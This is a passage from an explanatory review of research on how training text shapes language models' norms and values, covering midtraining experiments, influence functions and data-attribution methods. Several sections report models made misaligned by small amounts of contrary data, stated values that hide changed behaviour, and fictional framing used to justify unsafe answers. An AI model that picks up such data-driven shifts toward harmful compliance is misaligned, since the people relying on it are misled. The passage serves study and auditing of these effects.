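An auditor would like to know whether doubling the amount of text produces a larger effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the amount systematically in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter, which favours qualified crews with the fewest runs that year, or pick the cheapest crew.

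The researchers first trained the models on synthetic documents about clerks who follow the charter, and trained control copies on the same amount of unrelated text. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. Finally, they tested the models on cases in which the two conflicted. Each cell shows how often the models chose the crew the charter pointed to, followed by the rate for the control copies.

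| Training tokens | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11% / 12% | 18% / 21% | |
| 5 million | 11% / 10% | 39% / 29% | 48% / 40% |
| 19 million | | 49% / 18% | 46% / 32% |
| 50 million | 12% / 9% | 65% / 22% | 62% / 26% |
| 190 million | | | 75% / 43% |

More text clearly had a larger effect on the 12-billion-parameter model, but the smallest model hardly responded to any amount. A 110-billion-parameter model reached 90% with 190 million tokens and went no higher with a billion. So the amount of text predicts the effect only within a range, for one kind of document and a model large enough to learn from it.

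The control results are useful for another reason. The four 27-billion-parameter controls read nothing about the charter, yet chose its crew between 26% and 43% of the time. Their standard deviation is about 7.7 points. If s is the standard deviation between runs and each corpus gets k runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

SE = s√(2/k)

That is about 11 points with one run each and about 5 with five runs each. Some of the spread may come from the different amounts of unrelated text, though it doesn't rise or fall steadily with them.

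Tice and colleagues trained each of their models once, at a cost of about $35,000, so their margins of error measure variation between prompt wordings, not between training runs. If pretraining runs vary anything like this much, chance could easily explain the rise from 45% to 51% with negative documents, but not the fall to 9%.

The number of tokens also doesn't measure how the documents convey the norm. About half of the charter documents normally included worked examples of a clerk applying the rules. When Baines and colleagues replaced these with general descriptions, the 12-billion-parameter model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time instead of 65%. Results also depend on which model writes the text. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three language models, and training on 1,000 documents from each produced scores of 46.7%, 38.4% and 37.3%.

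In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a careful reader of training data could predict its effect. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as sycophancy, counting an increase only if it exceeded the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes. Leading language models that read samples of the data and predicted the outcome scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more elaborate system reached 0.80 by combining a close reading of the data with how often each behaviour had increased in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. These were concentrated fine-tuning datasets, and predictions about a scattered norm in a pretraining corpus would probably be worse. Even so, the result suggests that auditors would make better predictions with a record of past retraining tests.

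### Placement and later training

Tice and colleagues also varied when the models read the synthetic documents. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action on the article questions, this time without an instruction to be harmless after post-training.

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Positive, base model | Positive, post-trained | Negative, base model | Negative, post-trained |
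|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout training | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% | 51% | 27% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% | 67% | 45% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% | 74% | 46% |

In the base models, late documents had a larger effect with less than a tenth as many tokens. Weighting all tokens equally, as a whole-corpus audit does, would have ranked these models in the wrong order. After post-training, though, the effect of positive documents lasted best when they appeared throughout training, while negative documents raised the misaligned share only when they came late. These results are another reason to report training stages separately, but they don't establish a fixed weight for late text.

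Even a little contrary text in the final stage can outweigh a great deal of earlier text. Baines and colleagues changed 164 of the 8,192 task examples, or 2%, so that the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheaper crew. The 110-billion-parameter model had trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, but the rate at which it followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The control fell to 5% with the same examples, so the documents still had a small effect.

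When the researchers asked this model about the charter, its answers still recited the rules and expressed a preference for them over profit, about as often as those of the model trained without contrary examples. An auditor using only a questionnaire would have found no difference between the two models. For a norm about marriage, the test should combine direct questions about obedience with tasks in which the norm affects the answer, such as advising a couple who disagree about moving house.

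Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that when fine-tuning examples are ambiguous, two models fine-tuned on the same examples can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. Pretraining text may therefore matter most for norms that post-training does not clearly specify. For example, developers probably include many examples about refusing dangerous requests but fewer about which spouse should give way in a disagreement.

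### Synthetic documents and scattered norms

Documents written to teach a norm are probably more effective than a natural corpus because they agree with one another and stay on topic. A web corpus contains text that criticizes obedience as well as text that urges it. Tice and colleagues think their stories may have failed partly because so many tokens went to plot and scenery, as they also do in most novels that depict a marriage.

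Natural text is also more likely than the synthetic documents about AI to make a model associate a norm with a particular kind of speaker, such as a Victorian clergyman, rather than with the assistant. This is because the synthetic documents describe the character that the model plays in the test.

The quantity of text also differs. Tice and colleagues made their documents about 1% of the training text. If one document in 100,000 states that wives must obey, as in the earlier sampling example, the norm's share is about a thousand times smaller. Nobody knows whether a natural norm at that level has no effect, a thousandth of the effect, or a larger effect because thousands of other pages presuppose it.

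The filtered model is the best evidence on natural text because the researchers only removed human-written documents and added nothing. The fall from 45% to 31% suggests that ordinary writing about AI does affect behaviour. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, both positive and negative, along with some irrelevant pages, such as a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a networking course. The result shows an effect of discussing AI but can't isolate the effect of criticising it.

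A test for wifely obedience could avoid these problems at a modest cost. The auditor would continue training an open base model on real passages that endorse obedience, mixed with ordinary text. One control model would be trained on passages about marriage from the same sources that take no side, and another on synthetic documents that endorse obedience, with the same number of tokens. The auditor would repeat this with several amounts of text, and several runs for each, to measure how much weaker the effect of natural passages is than that of synthetic ones. The passages would probably affect the base model more than if they had been scattered through pretraining, because they would come late in training. If they still made no difference, the few similar passages in the original corpus would be unlikely to matter much on their own.

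## Tracing a model's behaviour back to training documents

An auditor running a retraining test has to decide in advance which passages to remove, and may choose the wrong ones. Training data attribution starts instead from something the model does, such as continuing "A good wife should" with "obey", and scores training documents by how much each contributed to it.

### Removing one document

In the ideal version, the auditor removes one document, retrains the model from scratch and sees what changes. Call the document z and the behaviour of interest, here the words "A good wife should obey", the query q. If θ stands for the trained model's parameters (its internal numbers) and θ(−z) for the parameters after retraining without z, then

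effect of z = L(q; θ(−z)) − L(q; θ)

where L is the loss. A positive effect means that the model finds the query less likely without the document, so the document supported the behaviour.

Measuring each document's effect by retraining the model without it would take a billion training runs for a corpus of a billion documents. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that researchers therefore use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. These functions use only the existing model to estimate how it would change if one training example had very slightly more or less weight.

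### The influence function

Training looks for the parameters that give the lowest average loss over all n documents. At that lowest point the average gradient is zero. (A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, showing how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases.) Giving document z a little extra weight ε moves the lowest point, and calculus shows that it moves by −H⁻¹∇L(z) for each unit of ε. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/n. Multiplying the resulting shift by the query's gradient gives an estimated effect of I(z, q)/n, where

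I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The right-hand gradient, ∇L(z), shows which parameters the document affects during training, and how strongly. The left-hand gradient, ∇L(q), shows which parameters the query depends on. H is the Hessian, a matrix of how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. Removing one document hardly moves the parameters where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the corpus constrains them, but it moves them a lot where the loss is flat. The inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into the resulting parameter change, accounting for cases where one parameter compensates for a change in another.

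An invented model with two parameters, a and b, shows why this matters. It predicts how strongly a text supports wifely obedience, from 0 to 1. The prediction is a for a novel and a + b for a sermon. The corpus has 80 novels and 20 sermons, each scored 1 if it supports obedience and 0 if it opposes it. Of the novels, 20 support obedience and 60 oppose it, while the sermons are split ten and ten. Training to minimise half the mean squared error gives a = 0.25 and b = 0.25, so the model predicts 0.25 for novels and 0.5 for sermons. The query is a new sermon that supports obedience. Its loss is 0.125 and its gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The Hessian of the mean training loss has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), and its inverse has rows (1.25, −1.25) and (−1.25, 6.25).

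| Document removed | Its gradient | Product of the two gradients | Influence | Estimated change in query loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting sermon | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 1.25 | +0.0125 | +0.0135 |
| Opposing sermon | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.0125 | −0.0128 |
| Supporting novel | (−0.75, 0) | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the gradients alone makes the novel look three-quarters as important as the supporting sermon, because both documents increase a. But removing the novel lowers a slightly and raises b by the same amount, so the prediction for sermons stays at 0.5. The inverse Hessian accounts for this offset and correctly gives the novel a score of zero.

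The estimates are good for single documents but poor for groups. Removing all ten supporting sermons raises the query's loss by 0.375, while their individual estimates add up to only 0.125. This is a serious problem for norms, since thousands of pages may repeat the same norm. Removing any single page would then change almost nothing, even if the pages together were the whole cause of the model's behaviour.

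The formula also assumes that training stopped at a true minimum, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that this assumption usually fails for neural networks, and that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Even an ideal estimate is unreliable, because two training runs on identical text differ by chance, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one document.

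### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 100 million parameters has a Hessian with 10 quadrillion entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways around this. All three first compress every gradient with random numbers, in a way that roughly preserves the products between gradients. In this study, the gradient for each weight matrix shrinks to 64 × 64 numbers. The researchers also scale each gradient to the same length, so scores run from −1 to 1. The methods differ in what they use for the Hessian:

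- GradSim (gradient similarity) leaves it out. This is the cheapest option, and in the example above it would give the novel credit for the sermon.
- TrackStar builds a substitute from the compressed gradients themselves. The substitute shows which directions are common to many gradients, and TrackStar gives those less weight, so a document doesn't score highly just for sharing generic features with the query.
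- K-FAC handles each layer of the network separately and approximates its part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. The two small matrices have two million between them. The price is an assumption that inputs and output gradients are independent.

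A refinement called EK-FAC corrects for that assumption but requires another pass through the training data. In a smaller trial, it raised the average retrieval score only from 55.9% to 56.1%, so Sindlinger and colleagues left it out of the main experiments.

### Text search as a baseline

BM25 is a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, and it ignores the model completely. It ranks a document by the query words it contains:

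score = Σ idf(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − c + c × length / average length))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, f is how often w appears in the document, idf(w) is larger for rarer words, and k and c are constants. Each further repetition of a word adds less to the sum, and documents get no advantage from being longer.

Any attribution method should have to beat a search engine, because otherwise an auditor could use the search engine and save the computing bill. Several have failed to do so. In studies that Sindlinger and colleagues review, the search algorithm BM25 was better than TrackStar and an earlier gradient method at finding documents that state a given fact. However, a document that states a fact is not necessarily one the model learned it from, so the gradient methods may have lost partly because the test favoured a search engine.

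BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query, so it is poorly suited to tracing norms. For the query "A wife must obey her husband", it gives similar scores to the sermon, villain, historian and joke examples from the opening section, and a low score to "He lets his wife manage the accounts", which implies a similar norm in different words. A gradient method could in principle distinguish these examples if the model learned different things from them.

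### Asking about a trait instead of one answer

An auditor usually wants to trace a pattern that runs through many answers. A preference for obedient wives, for example, will appear in a model's marriage advice, short stories and job references. The gradient of a single answer combines this preference with the answer's topic, format and names, so the top-scoring documents may match the answer only in its wording.

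Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a trait. They represent the trait as a direction v in the activity of one of the model's layers, like the persona vectors described earlier. If a(x) is the layer's activity on a test prompt x, then v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present, and the new score is

I(z, v) = ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Concept Influence changes only the left-hand gradient, which now shows which parameters would strengthen a trait. In one example, a fine-tuned model gave violent advice on revenge, with some remarks about privacy and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to groups of training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurant meals. Concept Influence, applied to an "evil" trait, led to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

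Kowal and colleagues also derive two approximations that need less compute. The vector filter measures how strongly a training example activates the trait, v · a(z). The projection difference subtracts the same measure for what the model would have written anyway, so an example scores highly only if it moves the model towards the trait.

| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
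| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

At these speeds, a sample of 300,000 short documents would take the vector filter about five hours and Concept Influence about four days. A billion would take the vector filter nearly two years and Concept Influence 37 years on the same hardware, not counting the time to compute the Hessian.

To test the scores, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad (extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong mathematics). They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again and had a language model rate how evil the answers were. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest lowered this rating more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest. The methods that needed less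 computation did well on opinions and medical advice, where the training text resembles the behaviour, but one of them, the vector filter, sometimes failed completely on the wrong mathematics.

The ranking of methods changed on real conversations. Training Qwen2 7B on the full English part of OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, which was the best result of any method.

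All of these tests used fine-tuning data. Half the examples in the synthetic datasets were bad, while a norm in a pretraining corpus may appear in only one document in 100,000. But the method suits values, and the directions it needs probably exist, since Yu and colleagues found one for each of the five moral foundations in base models. The difficulty is choosing the right direction. A direction that separates text about authority from other text would respond to a feminist attack on obedience as well as to the sermon. The auditor should build v from pairs of passages on the same subject and in the same genre, one endorsing obedience and one rejecting it.

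### Do the scores find the right text?

Most tests of attribution can't show whether a high-scoring document mattered, because nobody knows the true answer. Sindlinger and colleagues built a test with a known answer. They removed every sentence with a chosen property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the reduced version. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences must have made the difference. Finally, they checked whether influence scores for the model trained on the full corpus pointed to those sentences.

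The models used the GPT-2 architecture, with 125 million parameters for the smaller corpora and 356 million for the larger ones. Training text ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus. The researchers studied four grammatical patterns, testing each with pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They scored each training sentence by the difference between its influence on the correct sentence and its influence on the incorrect one, which cancels any influence common to both.

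The table covers the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns give the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that had the property.

| Pattern | Accuracy with / without the pattern in the corpus | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75% / 50% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86% / 54% | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "There are few cars" | 98% / 91% | 77% | 78% | 86% |
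| "Which girls ran?" | 59% / 45% | 37% | 15% | 50% |

K-FAC was best or tied for best on all four patterns. BM25 scored 100% on the first, where searching for "himself" finds text containing that word. It tied with K-FAC on the questions and did worse on the other two.

Many of K-FAC's apparent misses were related to the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it links "boy" with "his". Such sentences may well have helped the model, but they can't have been enough by themselves, because its accuracy was no better than guessing when the corpus contained no reflexives.

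Facts were harder to trace. The researchers also trained one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that contained both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and without many that contained only one half. The full model got 659 facts right that its corpus supported, and the reduced model still got 398 of them right. For the 261 it lost, only 26% of the best method's top ten results contained both halves of the fact. The figure was 35% for the Common Corpus model, on just 52 facts. TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC here, and both beat BM25.

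Two-thirds of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia facts mentioned only one of the two entities. About a fifth were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling gradients to equal length, which lets a single mention dominate a very short text. In an audit of norms, the same scaling could push headlines and slogans to the top of the ranking.

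The test is small by current standards. It uses one training run per model and searches a sample of 5 million sentences, and the "anymore" result is based on 33 questions. Still, it is the best evidence on pretraining so far, and it suggests that influence scores usually point towards relevant text, but that an auditor shouldn't assume the top ten documents contain what they were looking for.

For two of the four patterns, scoring the correct sentence alone was much worse at finding the removed text than scoring the difference between paired sentences. An auditor should therefore score the difference between "A wife should obey her husband" and a minimally changed version, such as "A husband should obey his wife".

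### Would a norm pass the same test?

Sindlinger and colleagues require that a filter be able to separate examples that have a property from those that don't, and that the model learn the property from specific examples rather than infer it from many others. They chose grammatical patterns because these seemed likely to meet both requirements, but the filters were still imperfect. The filter for the pattern in "There are few cars" caught 78% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, and the one for "Which girls ran?" caught 62%.

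Stated norms come closest to meeting the first condition. A filter can find "Wives must obey their husbands" and most of its variants. But if 25,000 documents state the norm, as in the earlier estimate for Dolma, a filter that catches 78% of them misses 5,500. Depicted norms are harder to filter out, because the filter would have to identify who gives way to whom in a story. Presupposed norms are almost impossible to filter out. An auditor can't delete every sentence that presupposes a husband's authority without deleting a large part of what people have written about marriage, and the retrained model would then differ in far more than one norm.

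The second condition is probably the bigger obstacle. A model can pick up a view of wives from the verbs that follow "she", from who owns the house in a novel and from whose job a biography mentions first, so no single passage carries the norm. The Wikipedia result suggests that much can survive removal, since the model recovered 60% of its answers from other text even for something as specific as a fact.

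The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to remove habits that Olmo learned from example dialogues in post-training, such as telling users "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and a word like "feeling" or "concern", but removing 10% of the documents, chosen by any of several attribution methods, didn't make the phrase less common. For most of the behaviours tested, the methods did no better than removing documents at random. They did work when the researchers mixed clearly harmful examples into harmless data. The most likely explanation is that thousands of ordinary replies together teach a general manner that includes the phrase.

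Some norms should still be suitable for attribution. The rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, for example, has distinctive words, and a model would struggle to infer it from text that never mentions it. It would be sensible to test attribution on norms like this first. Success wouldn't show that the method works for wifely obedience, but failure would be a strong reason not to try it there.

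### When the methods disagree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 attribution methods of four kinds: those based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-embedding models, and shared words (including BM25). They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and had every method score the same 1,000 documents. Methods of the same kind tended to represent documents similarly, though their rankings agreed less well. Rankings from different kinds of method had little in common, and this held across models of different sizes.

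The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was often above 75% when the two methods were of the same kind. Among pairs of different kinds, only shared words and text embeddings got above 65%.

These figures are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because the predictor was fitted separately for each query and could reverse a ranking if that improved its accuracy. An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a Kendall's τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. Gradient similarity and the full influence function predicted each other well, but their average rank correlation was negligible, which suggests that their rankings agreed on some queries and were reversed on others. An auditor with only one of the two rankings for a query couldn't tell whether the other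 would agree with it or reverse it.

Kowal and colleagues found a similar split. Methods that use a trait direction produced similar scores, while Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions, which share the same Hessian, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Part of this disagreement is legitimate, because finding documents that resemble an answer is a different task from finding documents whose removal would change it. Auditors who blame a set of documents based on one method need to state which task it performs, and ideally show that a different kind of method picks out some of the same text.

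### Errors along the training run

Influence functions look only at the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) objects that they can't separate the effect of a document in pretraining from its effect in fine-tuning. Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step instead. They ask what would have happened if the document had been missing from one particular update, with everything afterwards unchanged. The usual estimate is

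effect ≈ η ∇L(q; final)ᵀ × [product of (I − ηH) over all later steps] × ∇L(z; at that step)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1). Each later step shrinks or bends the document's original push. If a step preserves 99.9% of it, 37% is left after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000.

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares such estimates with the real effect, measured by repeating the training without the document in that update. The largest avoidable error arose because the formula assumes plain gradient descent, in which each update is proportional to the gradient, while developers nearly always use AdamW, which carries momentum from earlier steps and rescales each parameter's update. The paper derives a version of the formula for AdamW.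 The table shows rank correlations between the estimates and the real effects.

| Model and text | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

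The remaining error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in training, because the formula uses a linear approximation for each step and the small errors add up. Pretraining uses high learning rates for hundreds of thousands of steps, so estimates for documents seen early in training are likely to be the least reliable.

Correct estimates might not help with every decision either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers deleted examples or gave them more weight. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had already found mostly poor results across a range of tasks. The newer approximations are better, but these failures are a reason to treat a high score as a hypothesis about a document's influence.

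### Judging attribution by what it is good for

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about training text. A ranking of documents is useful only for the run that produced it, whereas an explanation could guide the choice of text for other models. An example of such an explanation is that dialogue between strangers helps a model reason about intentions.

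Matlin and colleagues want to test such explanations on a new corpus, against ways of selecting text that need less computing, with total computing held equal. If the attribution used as much computing as training on 10 billion more tokens, the other method should get those 10 billion tokens. They say their position fails if rules derived from attribution don't do better in this comparison. The paper reports no experiments, so the question is open.

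They also separate five questions that a single influence score can seem to answer at once:

- Which data contributed?
- What property of the data might explain this?
- Does that property predict results that nobody has looked at yet?
- Does changing the data change the behaviour?
- How does the data shape the model's internal computation?

A high influence score for a set of sermons shows at most that they affected the model's behaviour, not which of their features did. An auditor may notice that the sermons all mention obedience, but they also share archaic grammar and biblical names, and any of these could have produced the score.

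This is a good discipline, but the proposed contest is wrong for an audit. An auditor wants to know why a model favours obedient wives, and a true explanation is valuable even if no developer can use it to train a better model. A model may also have nothing left to learn from text that taught it something earlier, as Matlin and colleagues themselves point out. The third and fourth questions are the ones that matter for an audit. The auditor should use the explanation to predict which other passages will have high scores, then test the strongest candidates by retraining.

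### Has anyone traced a norm?

No published study appears to have traced a specific moral or social norm in a language model back to its pretraining text and confirmed the result by removing that text, though several come close.

The oldest work concerns word embeddings, which take little compute to retrain. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet and colleagues (2018) estimated how much each document in a corpus contributed to an embedding's gender bias. They then removed sets of documents, retrained the embedding and compared the new bias with their predictions. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) described the agreement as "remarkable". *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extended the idea to models whose training task differs from the test, and used it to alter gender bias in word2vec.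 These results are encouraging for tracing associations that a text presupposes, but an embedding is far simpler than a language model, and an association between "nurse" and "she" isn't a view about what women should do.

Toxicity is the best example of such tracing in language models. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) traced it in a 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion tokens of web text. Scoring whole documents by their influence on toxicity worked badly. Removing the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%, and removing half cut it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. A long document can contain one abusive comment in a thousand harmless words, and punctuation and words like "the" also contributed to the scores. The researchers then scored individual tokens, subtracted their influence on non-toxic text and selected 2%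 of tokens. Training the model to avoid those tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Training against text is a stronger intervention than leaving it out, so the result doesn't show that these tokens caused most of the toxicity.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, using invented facts for which they knew which documents contained the answer. The evidence was in a small part of each document, and averaging over the whole document obscured it with noise. Attribution was also worse when documents repeated the same information or when there were distracting documents. Both are problems for tracing norms, which writers often repeat and surround with other material.

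In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo 7B about food and clothing in 110 cultures and used word frequencies in its pretraining corpus to judge which answers it had memorised. The model gave more memorised answers for cultures that appeared often in the corpus, and it also named very common items whatever the culture. The study covers customs such as what people eat, but not what they ought to do.

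*Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources of social and scientific reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) defines social reasoning as interpreting people's beliefs, emotions, intentions and "everyday moral choices". The researchers ran TrackStar on text from Dolma 3 but found the scores for single documents too noisy, so they averaged them over larger regions of the corpus. The project's demonstration page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. To check the results, the team made the model unlearn selected text and measured what it lost. Unlearning is a weaker test than retraining, because a model can recover what it seemed to have lost.

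Averaging over regions is a promising way to trace diffuse norms, since effects too small to see in one document may show up across a hundred thousand. But this study traces an ability, and a model can correctly report that many people expect wives to defer without recommending that they do. Tracing the norm would require questions on which two equally able models could give different answers.

The work closest in subject is on animal welfare. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) cites another 2026 study, which found that advocates' edits to Wikipedia influenced models' predictions, and that concrete statements of companies' promises had more total influence than scorecards rating the companies. *Assert, don't describe* itself found that moralised wording shifted models more than vivid descriptions of the same scenes. If that holds for other norms, it may be easier to trace a model's behaviour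 to sermons that assert a norm than to novels that depict it. Other work has looked at values that models acquire later, in post-training. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, for example, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict these values from the data alone.

A first attempt at the missing study could use Olmo 3, whose corpus is open. The auditor would score random passages instead of whole documents, average the scores by source and genre, and run BM25 on the same sample for comparison. They would then repeat the procedure with the roles reversed. If sermons score equally highly for "A wife should obey her husband" and "A husband should obey his wife", the method has found text about marriage and obedience but hasn't shown where the norm came from.

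## When to use an audit and when to use attribution

An audit starts from the text and attribution starts from something a model did, so they suit different tasks. A developer choosing between two corpora can use an audit but not attribution, because no model has been trained on them yet. If an assistant tells a woman to obey her husband, attribution is the better fit, because an audit's totals for the whole corpus won't show where that answer came from. Other tasks fall between these cases, such as forecasting how a round of training will change a model's values or choosing which documents to remove.

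| Decision | Better starting point | What it needs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a corpus before training | Audit | The corpus, human labels and a classifier | Fresh labels on a new sample give the same totals, within the stated margin |
| Forecasting a model's values | Audit, plus the model as it stands before training | The new training data, the current weights and computing power to run the model on a sample | Predictions made before training beat a simple guess |
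| Explaining one bad answer | Attribution | The exact training data, the weights and enough computing power to score every document searched | Retraining without the flagged text changes the answer more than removing random text does |
| Choosing what to remove | Either | The corpus, the weights if using attribution, and several training runs | The behaviour weakens more than after random removal, and other abilities survive |

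### Describing a corpus and explaining an answer

A description of the corpus can succeed even if the model later behaves quite differently, because it doesn't describe the model. It is also the only one of these tasks that doesn't require model weights.

Explaining one answer requires searching far more of the corpus than an audit does. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* describes a search through all of a 160-billion-token corpus for an 8-billion-parameter model, but Olmo 3's pretraining stage used up to 37 times as many tokens. At that size, researchers usually search a sample. A random sample of 5 million of Dolma 3's 1.26 billion distinct documents would have about a 0.4% chance of including any particular page, so if one page caused the answer, the search would almost certainly miss it.

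Attribution has had clearer successes with post-training datasets, which are small enough to search in full. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* compared OLMo 2 7B just before and just after preference training. When the two versions responded differently to a prompt, it measured the difference in their internal activity and used this to trace a harmful behaviour to particular preference examples. Filtering the data and retraining reduced the behaviour.

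### Forecasting 265 values

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* is the most direct attempt to forecast a model's values from its data. It defines a value as a general consideration that influences answers to subjective questions, such as "mental health sensitivity" or "playfulness & humor". The test has 43,960 prompts, each with an implicit choice between two of 265 values. For each prompt, Claude Opus 4 wrote 14 sample replies, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring each value. A language model compared the tested model's reply with these samples to decide which value it favoured more. The researchers then gave each value i a score θᵢ, chosen to fit the results of all these contests:

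P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

If one value scores 1 point higher than another, it should win about 73% of their contests. Such scores describe some models better than others. In *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, the scores predicted unseen contests with 88.1% accuracy for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. Safety-related values, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose when the model learned from ordinary example dialogues and fell during preference training. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed little. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* also found that training on this preference data made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Many of the examples responsible used a fictional setting to justify an unsafe answer.

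To forecast such changes, the researchers represented each training example d by a vector u(d), the direction in which it should push the model, and each value by a vector v derived from the sample replies. The predicted shift in a value is the average over the dataset:

predicted shift = average of u(d) · v

They tried three ways of calculating u(d):

- *Activations* subtract the model's internal activity on its own reply from its activity on the reply in the dataset. For preference data, they subtract the rejected answer from the preferred one.
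- *Gradients* show how the model's internal activity would have to change to lower the loss on the example.
- *Text embeddings* make the same subtractions as activations, but with vectors from a separate OpenAI model that represents the meaning of a text. This is the closest of the three to an audit.

A positive predicted shift means little by itself, because many datasets may align with the same direction. The researchers therefore ranked all the values by predicted shift and by actual shift, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation (the ordinary correlation applied to ranks).

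The correlations were positive for most models and methods. Activations were the most consistent and worked better than text embeddings for preference training, but text embeddings worked better for example dialogues. In the workshop version of the study, Sun and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes during Olmo 3's preference training. But the methods failed on both stages of Olmo 3's training on example dialogues, and the researchers call their overall results "somewhat inconclusive".

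One comparison suggests that reading the data isn't always enough to predict its effect on a model. When researchers fine-tuned Olmo on buggy code, some safety-related values fell. Text embeddings, which represented the examples as harmless programming questions, failed to predict this, while predictions from activations correlated moderately with the observed changes. An auditor who correctly labelled the same examples as free of normative content would have missed their effect on the model's values.

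### One trait behind many values

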